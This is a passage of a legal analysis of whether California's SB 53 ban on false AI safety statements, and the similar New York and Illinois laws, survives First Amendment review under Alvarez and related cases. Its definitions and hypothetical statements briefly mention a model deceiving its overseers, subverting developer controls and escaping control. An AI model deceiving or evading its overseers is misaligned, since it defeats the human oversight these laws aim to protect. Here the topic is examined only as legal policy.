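# First Amendment limits on penalizing false or misleading AI safety statements

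## The California prohibition and the constitutional tests it faces

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Most of the act concerns disclosure. The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how they assess and manage the risk of catastrophe, and they must report on each new model they release. One clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about these matters. That clause made it a practical question whether a state may fine a company for saying something untrue about the dangers of its AI, because courts have extended First Amendment protection to a good deal of false speech.

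No court appears to have ruled on the clause, although in 2026 plaintiffs filed the first lawsuits over OpenAI's statements about safety. For now, whether the clause is constitutional has to be judged from its wording and from First Amendment rules that courts developed for other kinds of speech.

### What the clause forbids

The false-statement clause, subdivision (e) of Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, contains two prohibitions and an exemption. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) first prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its models pose or how it manages that risk. The second prohibition applies only to a large frontier developer, which may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". It is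 limited to large developers because the act requires only them to have a framework.

*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 11 analysis of the bill, sets out the definitions. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its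 developer or user. Information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form does not count, so a model that merely repeats a textbook poses no catastrophic risk under this definition.

The clause exempts any statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so a statement made in good faith can still violate the clause if it was unreasonable.

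The most important word for the First Amendment analysis is probably "statement". The legislature did not limit it to official filings, advertising, or the documents SB 53 requires companies to publish. It also did not require proof that anyone believed the statement, relied on it, or lost money because of it. Five invented statements, each assumed to be false, illustrate the range of speech the word covers.

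| Statement | Setting | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sales page | "Our model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons." |
| B | System card (a report published with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards) | "Before release we completed every safeguard test our framework requires." |
| C | Interview with the chief executive | "The chance of a catastrophe from our models is below one in a thousand." |
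| D | Testimony to a legislative committee | "We have never lost control of a model in testing." |
| E | Research paper | "We found no evidence that the model deceives its overseers." |

Read literally, the clause plausibly covers all the statements. Statement A concerns weapons and Statement D concerns loss of control, both of which appear in the definition of catastrophic risk. Statement C is explicitly about catastrophic risk, but it is an estimate, and estimates are hard to call false. Statement B falls under the second prohibition, and arguably under the first as well, since running safeguard tests is part of managing the risk.

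Statement E is the hardest to classify. A model that deceives its overseers does not necessarily threaten 50 lives. But SB 53 treats deception as a reportable "critical safety incident" if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state could fairly argue that a paper denying any sign of deception is a statement about catastrophic risk. It would also have to show that the developer made the statement. A chief executive who discusses the company's models in an interview presumably speaks for the company, but it is less obvious whether staff scientists do when they publish under their own names.

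Only Statement B appears in a document that the act requires. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as that report. The developer has more choice about whether to make such statements on a sales page or in an interview.

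### Who can be fined, and by whom

A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must obey the first prohibition, but the state cannot fine it under the act for a violation. The penalty section, the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025), applies only to a "large frontier developer" that makes a forbidden statement. California might try to pursue smaller companies under its general deception laws, which apply to businesses in every industry.

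The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The section contains no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether a claim repeated on ten web pages is one violation or ten. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

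Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer ran a given test, so the Attorney General will often need help from inside the company. SB 53 protects certain employees who report violations. The Assembly committee noted that this protection covers employees who report falsehoods in a large developer's framework or transparency reports.

### How the clause took its shape

SB 53 succeeded a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its recommendations in June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on those recommendations.

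The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis describes the bill as prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, with no good-faith exemption and no specified penalty amount. By September, the bill included a good-faith exemption and a separate prohibition on false claims about compliance with the framework. The September analysis lists the exemption among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

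This history matters to the constitutional argument, but perhaps less than either side would like. A court deciding whether the law leaves room for honest mistakes will look at what the exemption does, regardless of the bargaining behind it. There is also little sign that free speech concerns drove that bargaining. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to the bill in September. In their letter, as the committee reprinted it, they complained of a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also raised trade secrets, whistleblower rules and the bill's focus on large companies, but did not mention the First Amendment. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, supported the bill.

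The committee also recorded that the working group argued for more openness by comparing AI companies to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The working group said that frontier AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about their models' capabilities and risks, and that policymakers and outside experts need access to that knowledge. This argument directly supports compelled disclosure. It also lends some support to the false-statement clause, because denying a finding leaves the public as ignorant as hiding it does.

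The legislative findings in *California SB 53* (2025) also refer to advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk, and they declare an intent to create more transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the resulting system as one that trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. The account is sympathetic, and one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group. But it explains why California would say it needs the prohibition on false or misleading statements, because a state that relies on companies to describe their own safety work gets little from untrue descriptions.

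The false-statement clause seems to have remained unchanged through 2026, as no amendment to it has come to light. California's legislature did pass many AI bills that year. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes measures on employers, advertisers, chatbots and more. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognized system for auditing AI.

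### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted nearly the same words, so a ruling on California's clause would matter well beyond California.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which became law in December 2025, originally differed considerably from California's law. According to a summary published by the National Law Review, it said developers "shall not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions", and the ban covered only documents produced under the act. Governor Kathy Hochul had already negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

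The amendment removed "knowingly". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management. It also bars a large frontier developer from making such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". It again exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

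New York's ban became broader because the state no longer has to prove knowledge and the ban is no longer limited to required documents. It became narrower in other ways. The word "materially" now comes before "false" as well as "misleading", which should protect a developer that gets a trivial detail wrong. The ban also no longer mentions omissions, and a developer can now invoke the exemption.

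Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. It too takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's two prohibitions and its exemption, including the phrases "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Like California's law, the bill does not include the word "knowingly". The enacted law kept the ban and the good-faith exception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

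Both states set higher penalties than California for repeat offenders, with maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can bring a case. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which could make a claim like Statement B much easier to disprove.

### Why the First Amendment applies

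The text of the First Amendment restrains only Congress. But the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids the states to deprive any person of liberty without due process of law, and since the 1920s the Supreme Court has treated freedom of speech as part of that liberty. California's legislature therefore works under the same limit as Congress. That limit applies even though SB 53 imposes a civil penalty rather than a criminal one. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court applied the First Amendment even to a libel suit for damages between private parties.

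The First Amendment also protects companies' speech. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money to influence many referendums. It reasoned that the value of speech in informing the public does not depend on whether the speaker is a corporation. A frontier developer that discusses its models' dangers can therefore invoke the First Amendment much as a scientist or a newspaper could.

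How much protection the developer gets depends first on whether the law regulates speech because of its content or for other reasons. A ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker is saying. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a town code that set different limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to an event. It held that a law is content-based if it distinguishes speech by topic or message.

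By that standard, the false-statement clause looks content-based, because an official has to decide what a statement is about before knowing whether the clause applies. A developer may violate SB 53 by misstating its model's ability to help build a weapon, but not by misstating its electricity use. The clause does not favor one viewpoint over another, which would be a worse defect, since it covers developers that falsely exaggerate their model's danger as well as those that play it down.

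California can reasonably reply that laws against fraud and false advertising also depend on what the speaker said, and that courts do not treat all of them with suspicion. The Supreme Court allows states to punish a few historical categories of speech, including fraud, without meeting the usual tests. If a statement falls outside those categories, a court has to choose a level of scrutiny, which determines how much the state must prove to justify the law.

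### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Strict scrutiny is the default for content-based laws. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that laws rarely survive this test in practice, because the government must show that its law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests". California would have little trouble showing a compelling interest, since preventing mass casualties is about as compelling as an interest can be. States usually lose on tailoring, which requires them to show that the restriction really serves the interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it as well. For Statement C, California would have to explain why preventing catastrophes requires it to fine a company over a number that its chief executive gave in an interview.

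Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, of which advertising is the main example. The test comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. A court first asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading. If so, the state must show that its interest is substantial, that the law directly advances that interest, and that the law restricts no more speech than is reasonably needed.

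The first step largely decides a case about falsehood, because misleading commercial speech has no First Amendment protection. A state that proves an advertisement misleading does not have to address the questions about interest and tailoring. Suppose the company behind Statement A knows that its model can in fact give expert-level help with biological weapons. If a court classes the sales page as commercial speech, California has a very strong case. If the company makes the same claim in a research paper and the court does not class it as commercial speech, California may have to satisfy strict scrutiny or show that the claim is fraud.

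The choice of test can be unsettled, as a dispute over another California law shows. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. xAI sued to block it, and on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the case. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, Bernal started from strict scrutiny as the default, then concluded that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models on the market.

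A gentler test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies to laws that make businesses disclose plain facts. Bernal declined to use it and applied *Central Hudson* instead. Bernal found it too early to say whether AB 2013 required more than necessary, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning. As of June 2026 the case was on appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

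Bernal's reasoning only partly applies to the false-statement clause. AB 2013 requires companies to speak, whereas the clause punishes them for what they say, often when no law required them to say anything. The idea that a disclosure is commercial because it helps people compare products also fits Statement A, which appears on a sales page, far better than Statement D, a company's answer to a committee of lawmakers.

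## When the First Amendment protects a lie: United States v. Alvarez

The government generally cannot punish a statement just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down a federal law against lying about military medals. The six justices split between two opinions with different reasoning, neither of which had majority support. Whether California's false-statement clause is valid depends partly on which of these opinions a court follows.

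### The water board and the medal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez attended a public meeting in Claremont, California, his first as a member of a local water board. He introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Congressional Medal of Honor, the country's highest military award, in 1987. He had also claimed to have played hockey for the Detroit Red Wings. None of this was true. As far as the record showed, he lied about the medal to gain respect, not to get a job, money or any privilege reserved for medal holders.

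The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim, in speech or writing, to have received any military decoration authorized by Congress. The maximum sentence was six months in prison, or a year if the lie concerned the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone believed the claim or that the speaker gained by it. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept the right to argue that the Act was unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit agreed with him, while the Tenth Circuit upheld the Act in another case. The Supreme Court affirmed the Ninth Circuit's decision on June 28, 2012.

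The Act banned falsehoods about one subject in every setting, much as California's false-statement clause later did with catastrophic risk.

### Kennedy: no general exception for false speech

Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a plurality of four justices. He began with the historical categories of speech that the government may punish for its content. These include incitement, obscenity, defamation, true threats and fraud, but not false speech in general.

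The government pointed out that the Court had often described false statements as worthless. Kennedy answered that those remarks all came from cases about defamation, fraud or some other legally recognized harm. Falsity mattered in those cases, but it did not decide them on its own. The Court had never considered a law that "targets falsity and nothing more".

Kennedy accepted that the government may punish perjury, lying to federal officials and impersonating officials. In his view, such laws protect the work of courts and agencies, so their validity does not mean the government may punish a lie told to anyone, anywhere. The government also had not produced evidence of a long tradition of punishing false statements generally, which it needed to establish a new category of unprotected speech.

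Kennedy was also troubled by the Act's breadth. It applied to a whispered conversation at home as much as to a public meeting, whether or not the liar was trying to gain anything. If Congress could punish lies about medals, he reasoned, it could do the same for "an endless list of subjects". But he said the government may restrict lies told to commit fraud or to obtain something of value, such as money or a job offer.

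Because the Act fell outside the historical categories, Kennedy subjected it to "exacting scrutiny", which he applied much as courts apply strict scrutiny. He had no doubt that protecting the medal's honor was important. But the government also had to show that the ban was "actually necessary", and he found no evidence that lies like Alvarez's had lowered the public's opinion of military awards. Truthful replies, or counterspeech, seemed to have worked well enough. People mocked Alvarez online, the press reported the lie, and a fellow board member called for his resignation. Kennedy added that a public database of medal winners would make such claims easy to check without punishing anyone.

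This reasoning is a problem for California because the false-statement clause, like the Stolen Valor Act, applies in every setting and whether or not the speaker gains anything. The state's best answer is to rely on Kennedy's separate treatment of lies told for gain. A company that posts Statement A on its sales page, knowing it is false, is trying to win customers. It is harder to say what a chief executive gains by giving a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe in an interview, unless improving the company's general reputation counts.

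### Breyer: weigh the harm to speech against the need for the law

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that the Act was invalid but rejected Kennedy's approach of sorting speech into categories. He applied what he called intermediate scrutiny, asking whether the Act did more harm to speech than its purpose could justify, taking into account whether a less restrictive law would work.

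Breyer applied a less strict test because false statements about easily checked facts are less likely than true ones to contribute to public debate. But he thought such statements could still have value. A lie can protect someone's privacy, comfort a sick person or stop a panic, and even a deliberately false claim can help a scientific or philosophical discussion. The threat of prosecution may also silence people who are telling the truth but fear making a mistake. And a government with broad power to punish falsehood could use it selectively, for example by prosecuting a pacifist who falsely claims to be a war hero while ignoring similar lies by members of other political groups.

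Breyer read the Act as applying only to people who knew that their claim was false and meant others to believe it. That reduced the danger to honest speakers, but he still found the Act too broad. In his concurrence, he reviewed other laws against lying and found that nearly all contain some further limit. Fraud generally requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered a loss. Perjury requires a material falsehood told under oath. Defamation concerns statements that damage a particular person's reputation, and trademark law focuses on commercial activity that is likely to confuse buyers. Laws against hoaxes about crimes or catastrophes either require foreseeable public harm or cover lies that are very likely to cause it.

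The Stolen Valor Act had no comparable limit. Breyer thought Congress could write a better statute, which might require proof that the lie "caused specific harm or at least was material", or cover only the lies or settings most likely to do damage. He warned that political lies would remain difficult to regulate, because they are more likely to change what people do, but prosecuting them is also more likely to turn into censorship.

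Breyer applied intermediate scrutiny because medals are an easily verifiable subject. He distinguished laws against false statements about "philosophy, religion, history, the social sciences, the arts, and the like", which he said had called for strict scrutiny in many contexts. This distinction matters for AI because a statement about whether a company ran a test resembles a claim to hold a medal, while a prediction about the effects of a new technology is much closer to the subjects on Breyer's list.

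### Alito: lies have no value, but some truths are not for the state to decide

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have upheld the Act. He argued that false factual statements have no First Amendment value of their own, and that courts protect them only where punishing them would deter people from saying things that are true or otherwise valuable. Alvarez's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the Act would not deter any truthful speech.

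Alito emphasized that the Act was narrow. It covered claims about objective facts that the government could nearly always prove or disprove and that the speaker personally knew. Prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the speaker knew the claim was false. The Act did not apply to satire or theater, and it favored no political viewpoint.

He also thought the harm was real. More than 600 people in Virginia had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor in a single year, and investigators in one region had found 12 men who used false claims to take more than $1.4 million in veterans' benefits. He dismissed the proposed database because the Defense Department had said it could list only recipients of certain top honors awarded since 2001.

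California should be cautious about counting Alito's opinion as support. He warned of "broad areas" in which punishing false speech would endanger true speech, including the social sciences and "other matters of public concern" (text on FindLaw). He thought it dangerous to let the government decide what is true there, even on points where most scholars agree. He also contrasted the Act with hypothetical laws against false statements about "history, science, and similar matters". A law on catastrophic AI risk concerns both science and public policy, so some of its applications fall in the area where Alito wanted speakers to have room for error.

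### Which opinion controls

According to SCOTUSblog's summary, six justices gave such lies some protection but disagreed about how much, and three gave them none. Kennedy's opinion had four votes, Breyer's two and Alito's three. A majority therefore agreed on the result but not on which test to apply.

When no opinion has a majority, lower courts apply *Marks v. United States* (1977) and follow the opinion that supported the result on the narrowest grounds, which excludes the dissent. Breyer's opinion is usually the better candidate because fewer laws would fail his intermediate test than Kennedy's stricter one. Any law that fails Breyer's test would also fail Kennedy's.

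The vote count supports the same conclusion. Breyer held the deciding votes on laws against lying about simple facts. If such a law had satisfied both him and Alito, it would have had five votes even with Kennedy's group opposed. If Breyer had found it too broad, his two votes and Kennedy's four would have defeated it. The count is only a rough guide to the present Court, however, because Kennedy, Breyer, Scalia and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined Kennedy, have all left it.

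Courts often avoid choosing between Kennedy's approach and Breyer's. In *United States v. Swisher* (2016), the Ninth Circuit struck down a ban on wearing unearned medals, concluding that it failed under both. Courts can also avoid the choice by finding that a law restricts political speech, which was already subject to strict scrutiny. A developer challenging SB 53 would probably argue that the clause restricts political speech.

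### A checklist for the false-statement clause

Breyer's survey works well as a checklist because it shows which limits legislatures have normally put in laws that punish lies. He did not present it as a formal test or require a law to have every limit he mentioned.

| Limiting feature | Example of a law that has it | Stolen Valor Act of 2005 | False-statement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of falsity | Ban on terrorism hoaxes | Yes, as Breyer read it | Partly, through the good-faith exemption |
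| Materiality | Perjury | No | Yes |
| Specific harm | Fraud | No | No |
| Specific victim | Defamation | No | No |
| Specific setting | Perjury, which requires an oath | No | No |

The clause handles materiality better than the Act did, and that may be enough to uphold it. Breyer suggested that Congress might repair the Act by requiring materiality instead of proof of specific harm, so California can argue that it followed his advice. It can also argue that the clause targets an especially harmful kind of lie, namely lies about the risk of mass deaths or enormous property damage.

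SB 53 sets a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophe, but it does not require any connection between the false statement and a catastrophe. Laws against hoaxes do require a similar connection to harm. A caller who invents a bomb threat can cause an evacuation within minutes. A developer that falsely denies a danger will usually cause harm more slowly, perhaps because a customer uses the model carelessly or a regulator decides not to act. That harm could be far greater than an evacuation, but it would be difficult to trace to one statement.

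SB 53's clause is harder to defend than the Stolen Valor Act on the question of knowledge, because the state can fine an honest but careless developer. Breyer found the Act too broad even after reading a knowledge requirement into it. But Alvarez faced a criminal conviction, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. Breyer's concern about chilling speech was largely about prosecution, although a fine of up to $1 million would also make a company careful about what it says.

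The clause applies in any setting. California could respond that it covers only a small number of companies speaking about their own products, which excludes the family conversations and barroom boasts that worried Breyer. But Breyer also observed that few laws, if any, ban lying without further limits, "even a lie about one particular matter", so restricting the clause to one subject does not by itself answer his objection.

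Judged by the checklist, the clause looks defensible under Breyer's approach for statements of plain fact. Statement B is the best example, because a developer either completed every test its framework required or did not, and it is well placed to know.

### Congress rewrites the medal law

In 2013, Congress passed a new Stolen Valor Act, which punishes lies about military honors only if the speaker intends to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, as Hudson's *United States v. Alvarez (2012)* explains in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. This was a safer course than adding a materiality requirement, and it is close to the line Kennedy drew around lies told for material gain. Under the new Act, the government could not convict someone who told Alvarez's lie only to impress a water board.

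A similar revision of SB 53 would require California to prove that a developer made a false safety claim to obtain something, such as a sale, an investment or a government contract. California could still easily punish Statement A, but it often could not punish Statement E, which is in a research paper, unless it showed that the company published the paper to win business. The present clause requires no such proof, so California cannot defend it simply by comparing it to the 2013 Act.

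### Campaign lies

The first major tests of *Alvarez* in the lower courts involved elections. Minnesota made it a crime to spread false campaign material about a ballot question knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. Groups that opposed school-funding measures challenged the law. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and struck it down. The court reasoned that *Alvarez* had not involved political speech or weakened its protection. It considered counterspeech a better remedy and objected that anyone, including a political opponent, could start a proceeding by filing a complaint.

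Ohio had a similar law against false statements about candidates. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* arose when an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing Representative Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, and Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission. In 2014 the Supreme Court decided only that the group could challenge the law without waiting for a prosecution. Two years later the Sixth Circuit struck the law down under strict scrutiny. It objected, among other things, that the law covered immaterial falsehoods and that the state did not screen out frivolous complaints.

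These cases show that a law restricting political speech can be unconstitutional even if it has a knowledge requirement. The courts' other objections apply less well to California's law. Its false-statement clause covers only material statements, and only the Attorney General can bring a case, so a rival company cannot start proceedings. But the Attorney General is an elected politician and could choose cases for political reasons.

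The harder issue is whether AI safety claims are political speech. Although people don't vote on a developer's test results as they do on a school tax, whether and how to regulate AI is a public controversy, and companies make safety claims to influence it. The campaign cases would be most useful to a developer defending a statement like D, made to legislators considering what the law should be.

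### Lies that get someone through the door

*Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018) bears more directly on SB 53 because Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial courts in California. Idaho had passed a law against undercover farm investigations after activists released video of workers abusing cows at a dairy. The court separately examined each kind of lie the law prohibited.

The court struck down a ban on using misrepresentation to enter an agricultural facility. It thought that a lie told just to get inside did not necessarily harm the owner or bring the liar any material gain. It upheld a ban on using misrepresentation to obtain a facility's records, since someone who gets records that way may gain something valuable and injure the owner. It also upheld a ban on lying to get a job with the intent to cause economic or other injury. Kennedy had specifically mentioned job offers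 as something a person might not be entitled to get by lying.

A court in another circuit might draw the line between protected and punishable lies differently. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Reynolds* (2021), the Eighth Circuit upheld Iowa's ban on entering a farm by deception because it regarded the resulting trespass as a legal harm. But it struck down the state's ban on lying in a job application because, without a materiality requirement, the ban covered lies that could not have affected the decision to hire. That reasoning should encourage California.

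*Wasden* encourages a court to ask what the speaker gains from a particular falsehood or what the falsehood harms. For Statement A, the answer is straightforward if customers buy the model because they believe it is safe. For Statement D, California could say that the developer obtained lighter regulation. A court might not count that as a material gain, since almost everyone in a political debate hopes to benefit from the outcome.

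### California's election deepfakes

California lost a case about false speech, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls had made a video mocking Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, using an AI imitation of her voice. Governor Newsom denounced the video and later signed two bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated recordings or images. One of the bills, AB 2839, restricted the distribution of "materially deceptive" media about candidates and elections. Kohls and the satirical website The Babylon Bee both sued.

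California compared AB 2839 to laws against fraud, arguing that deepfakes deceive voters into changing how they vote. Judge John Mendez rejected the comparison because the law did not require anyone to rely on the deepfake or suffer an actual injury. Mendez wrote that an intent to deceive was not enough under *Alvarez*. SB 53's clause also requires neither reliance nor injury. California may be able to show that particular safety claims were fraudulent, but it probably cannot defend the entire clause as a law against fraud.

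Mendez did not have to decide whether Kennedy's or Breyer's opinion controlled, because both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found that California had not used the least restrictive means. The state could have limited the law to falsehoods that caused a recognized legal harm, or to falsehoods about demonstrable facts such as the time and place of voting. It could also have relied more on fact-checking and other counterspeech. Mendez also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

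AB 2839 defined "materially deceptive" media as altered or fabricated content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. The word "materially" did little to limit the law because this definition concerned how real the content looked. SB 53 does not define "materially", but courts normally use the word to mean that a falsehood is important enough to affect a decision, which is a more useful limit.

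AB 2839 had other defects that SB 53's false-statement clause does not share. It punished deepfakes that could harm a candidate but allowed flattering ones, which Mendez called viewpoint discrimination. It also allowed any recipient of a deepfake to sue, which Mendez considered its most significant departure from traditional laws against harmful speech. Mendez relied heavily on the viewpoint problem to reject California's argument that the law's valid applications could save it, so a court considering SB 53 would have more reason to separate the clause's valid applications from its invalid ones.

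The ruling on AB 2839 appears to remain in force. The appeal now before the Ninth Circuit concerns the companion law, AB 2655, which requires large online platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), Mendez blocked that law in August 2025 solely because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not rule on the First Amendment claims.

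The Ninth Circuit could therefore decide the appeal without mentioning *Alvarez*. But in the Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the video platform Rumble and several of the content creators also ask the court to find that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. Both briefs are dated March 11, 2026. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, lists no later events, and the court does not appear to have decided the appeal.

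The companies that won these cases were defending political satire and the right to host other people's speech. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used *Alvarez* to decide whether a state may punish a company for false claims about its own product's safety.

### Statements C and D under a bare ban

A hypothetical California law would make it illegal to say Statement C or Statement D if the statement is false. The law would have no materiality requirement and no exemptions, and it would apply in any setting.

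Statement C is the chief executive's claim, in an interview, that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a thousand. Kennedy would almost certainly have rejected the ban. The statement belongs to no historical category of unprotected speech unless it was part of a fraud, and other experts can answer it by publishing their own estimates. Breyer would probably have rejected the ban too, and might well have used strict scrutiny, because nobody can look up the true probability as they can a list of medal winners. Even Alito would have had difficulty upholding it, because the state would have to decide a disputed scientific question of great public concern to prove the estimate false. The case would look different if the executive privately believed the chance was one in ten, since the falsehood would then concern something the executive knew. But a bare ban would also apply to an executive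 who sincerely believed the stated number.

Statement D, the assurance to a legislative committee that the company has never lost control of a model in testing, is much closer to Alvarez's claim about the medal. If the meaning of "lost control" is clear, the company's records should show whether it happened. Kennedy accepted laws against lying to officials, so he would probably have allowed a ban confined to testimony. A bare ban would also punish someone for saying the same thing at a dinner party, and he objected to that kind of breadth. Breyer would likely have found it too broad for the same reason, and he would have noted that laws against lying to officials require the lie to be material. Alito might have upheld it if he could read it, as he read the Stolen Valor Act, to require that the speaker know the statement is false. On that reading, the Court would have struck down a bare ban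 on Statement D by the same six-to-three vote.

The actual clause could divide the justices differently. Its materiality requirement might lead Breyer and Kagan to side with California in a case about Statement D. But the clause also lets the state fine a developer that sincerely but unreasonably believed its testimony, whereas Alito defended the Stolen Valor Act on the understanding that it punished only people who knew they were lying.

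## Fraud: which lies a state may punish

Fraud is deception that gets someone to give something up, usually money. In *Alvarez*, Kennedy and Breyer accepted that a state may punish fraud. If California proved that a false safety claim was fraudulent, the developer would have no First Amendment defense, even if it made the claim in an interview or a research paper. But many lies are not fraud, and the false-statement clause does not require the state to prove most of what separates fraud from other lies.

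### The elements of fraud

Suppose a dealer winds back a car's odometer and tells a buyer that the car has traveled 30,000 miles, when it has really traveled 130,000. Under the common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case, the buyer generally has to prove six things to win a fraud suit:

1. The dealer made a false representation. The altered odometer would count even if the dealer said nothing.
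2. The mileage was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to buy.
3. The dealer knew the figure was false, or was reckless about whether it was true.
4. The dealer intended the buyer to rely on it.
5. The buyer did rely on it, and was justified in doing so.
6. The buyer lost something as a result, such as the difference between the price and the car's real value.

A dealer who honestly misread the odometer has not committed fraud. A dealer whose lie the buyer recognized has not committed fraud either, but may have broken some other law.

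The Supreme Court held in *Neder v. United States* (1999) that federal prosecutors need not prove reliance or injury under the mail and wire fraud statutes, because those statutes punish the scheme whether or not it works. Prosecutors must still prove materiality, an intent to defraud, and a plan to obtain money or property.

There are good reasons to leave fraud outside the First Amendment. It injures the listener in a way the law has recognized for centuries, and the victim often learns the truth only after paying. Fraud also requires knowledge and intent, which protects speakers who make honest mistakes about a product.

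Other punishable lies do different damage. Defamation injures the person the speaker talks about, not the listener, so a developer that overstates the safety of its own model does not defame anyone, though it might if it falsely accused a rival of skipping tests. Perjury requires an oath, but 18 U.S.C. § 1001 punishes knowing and willful lies to federal officials about material facts even without one. None of these offenses requires proof that the liar obtained money.

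### Telemarketers and the veterans' charity

*Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) is the Supreme Court's main explanation of how a state can bring a fraud case over speech that the First Amendment otherwise protects. The defendants were professional fundraisers who telephoned people for VietNow, a charity for Vietnam veterans. Their contracts let them keep 85% of what Illinois donors gave. Between July 1987 and the end of 1995, they collected about $7.1 million and kept slightly more than $6 million.

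The Illinois Attorney General sued in 1991 and attached sworn statements from 44 donors. Callers had told donors that their money would pay for food baskets, job training and rent for disabled veterans. When one donor asked how much would go toward fundraising expenses, the caller replied that "90% or more goes to the vets." A caller told another donor that there would be no labor expenses because all the members were volunteers.

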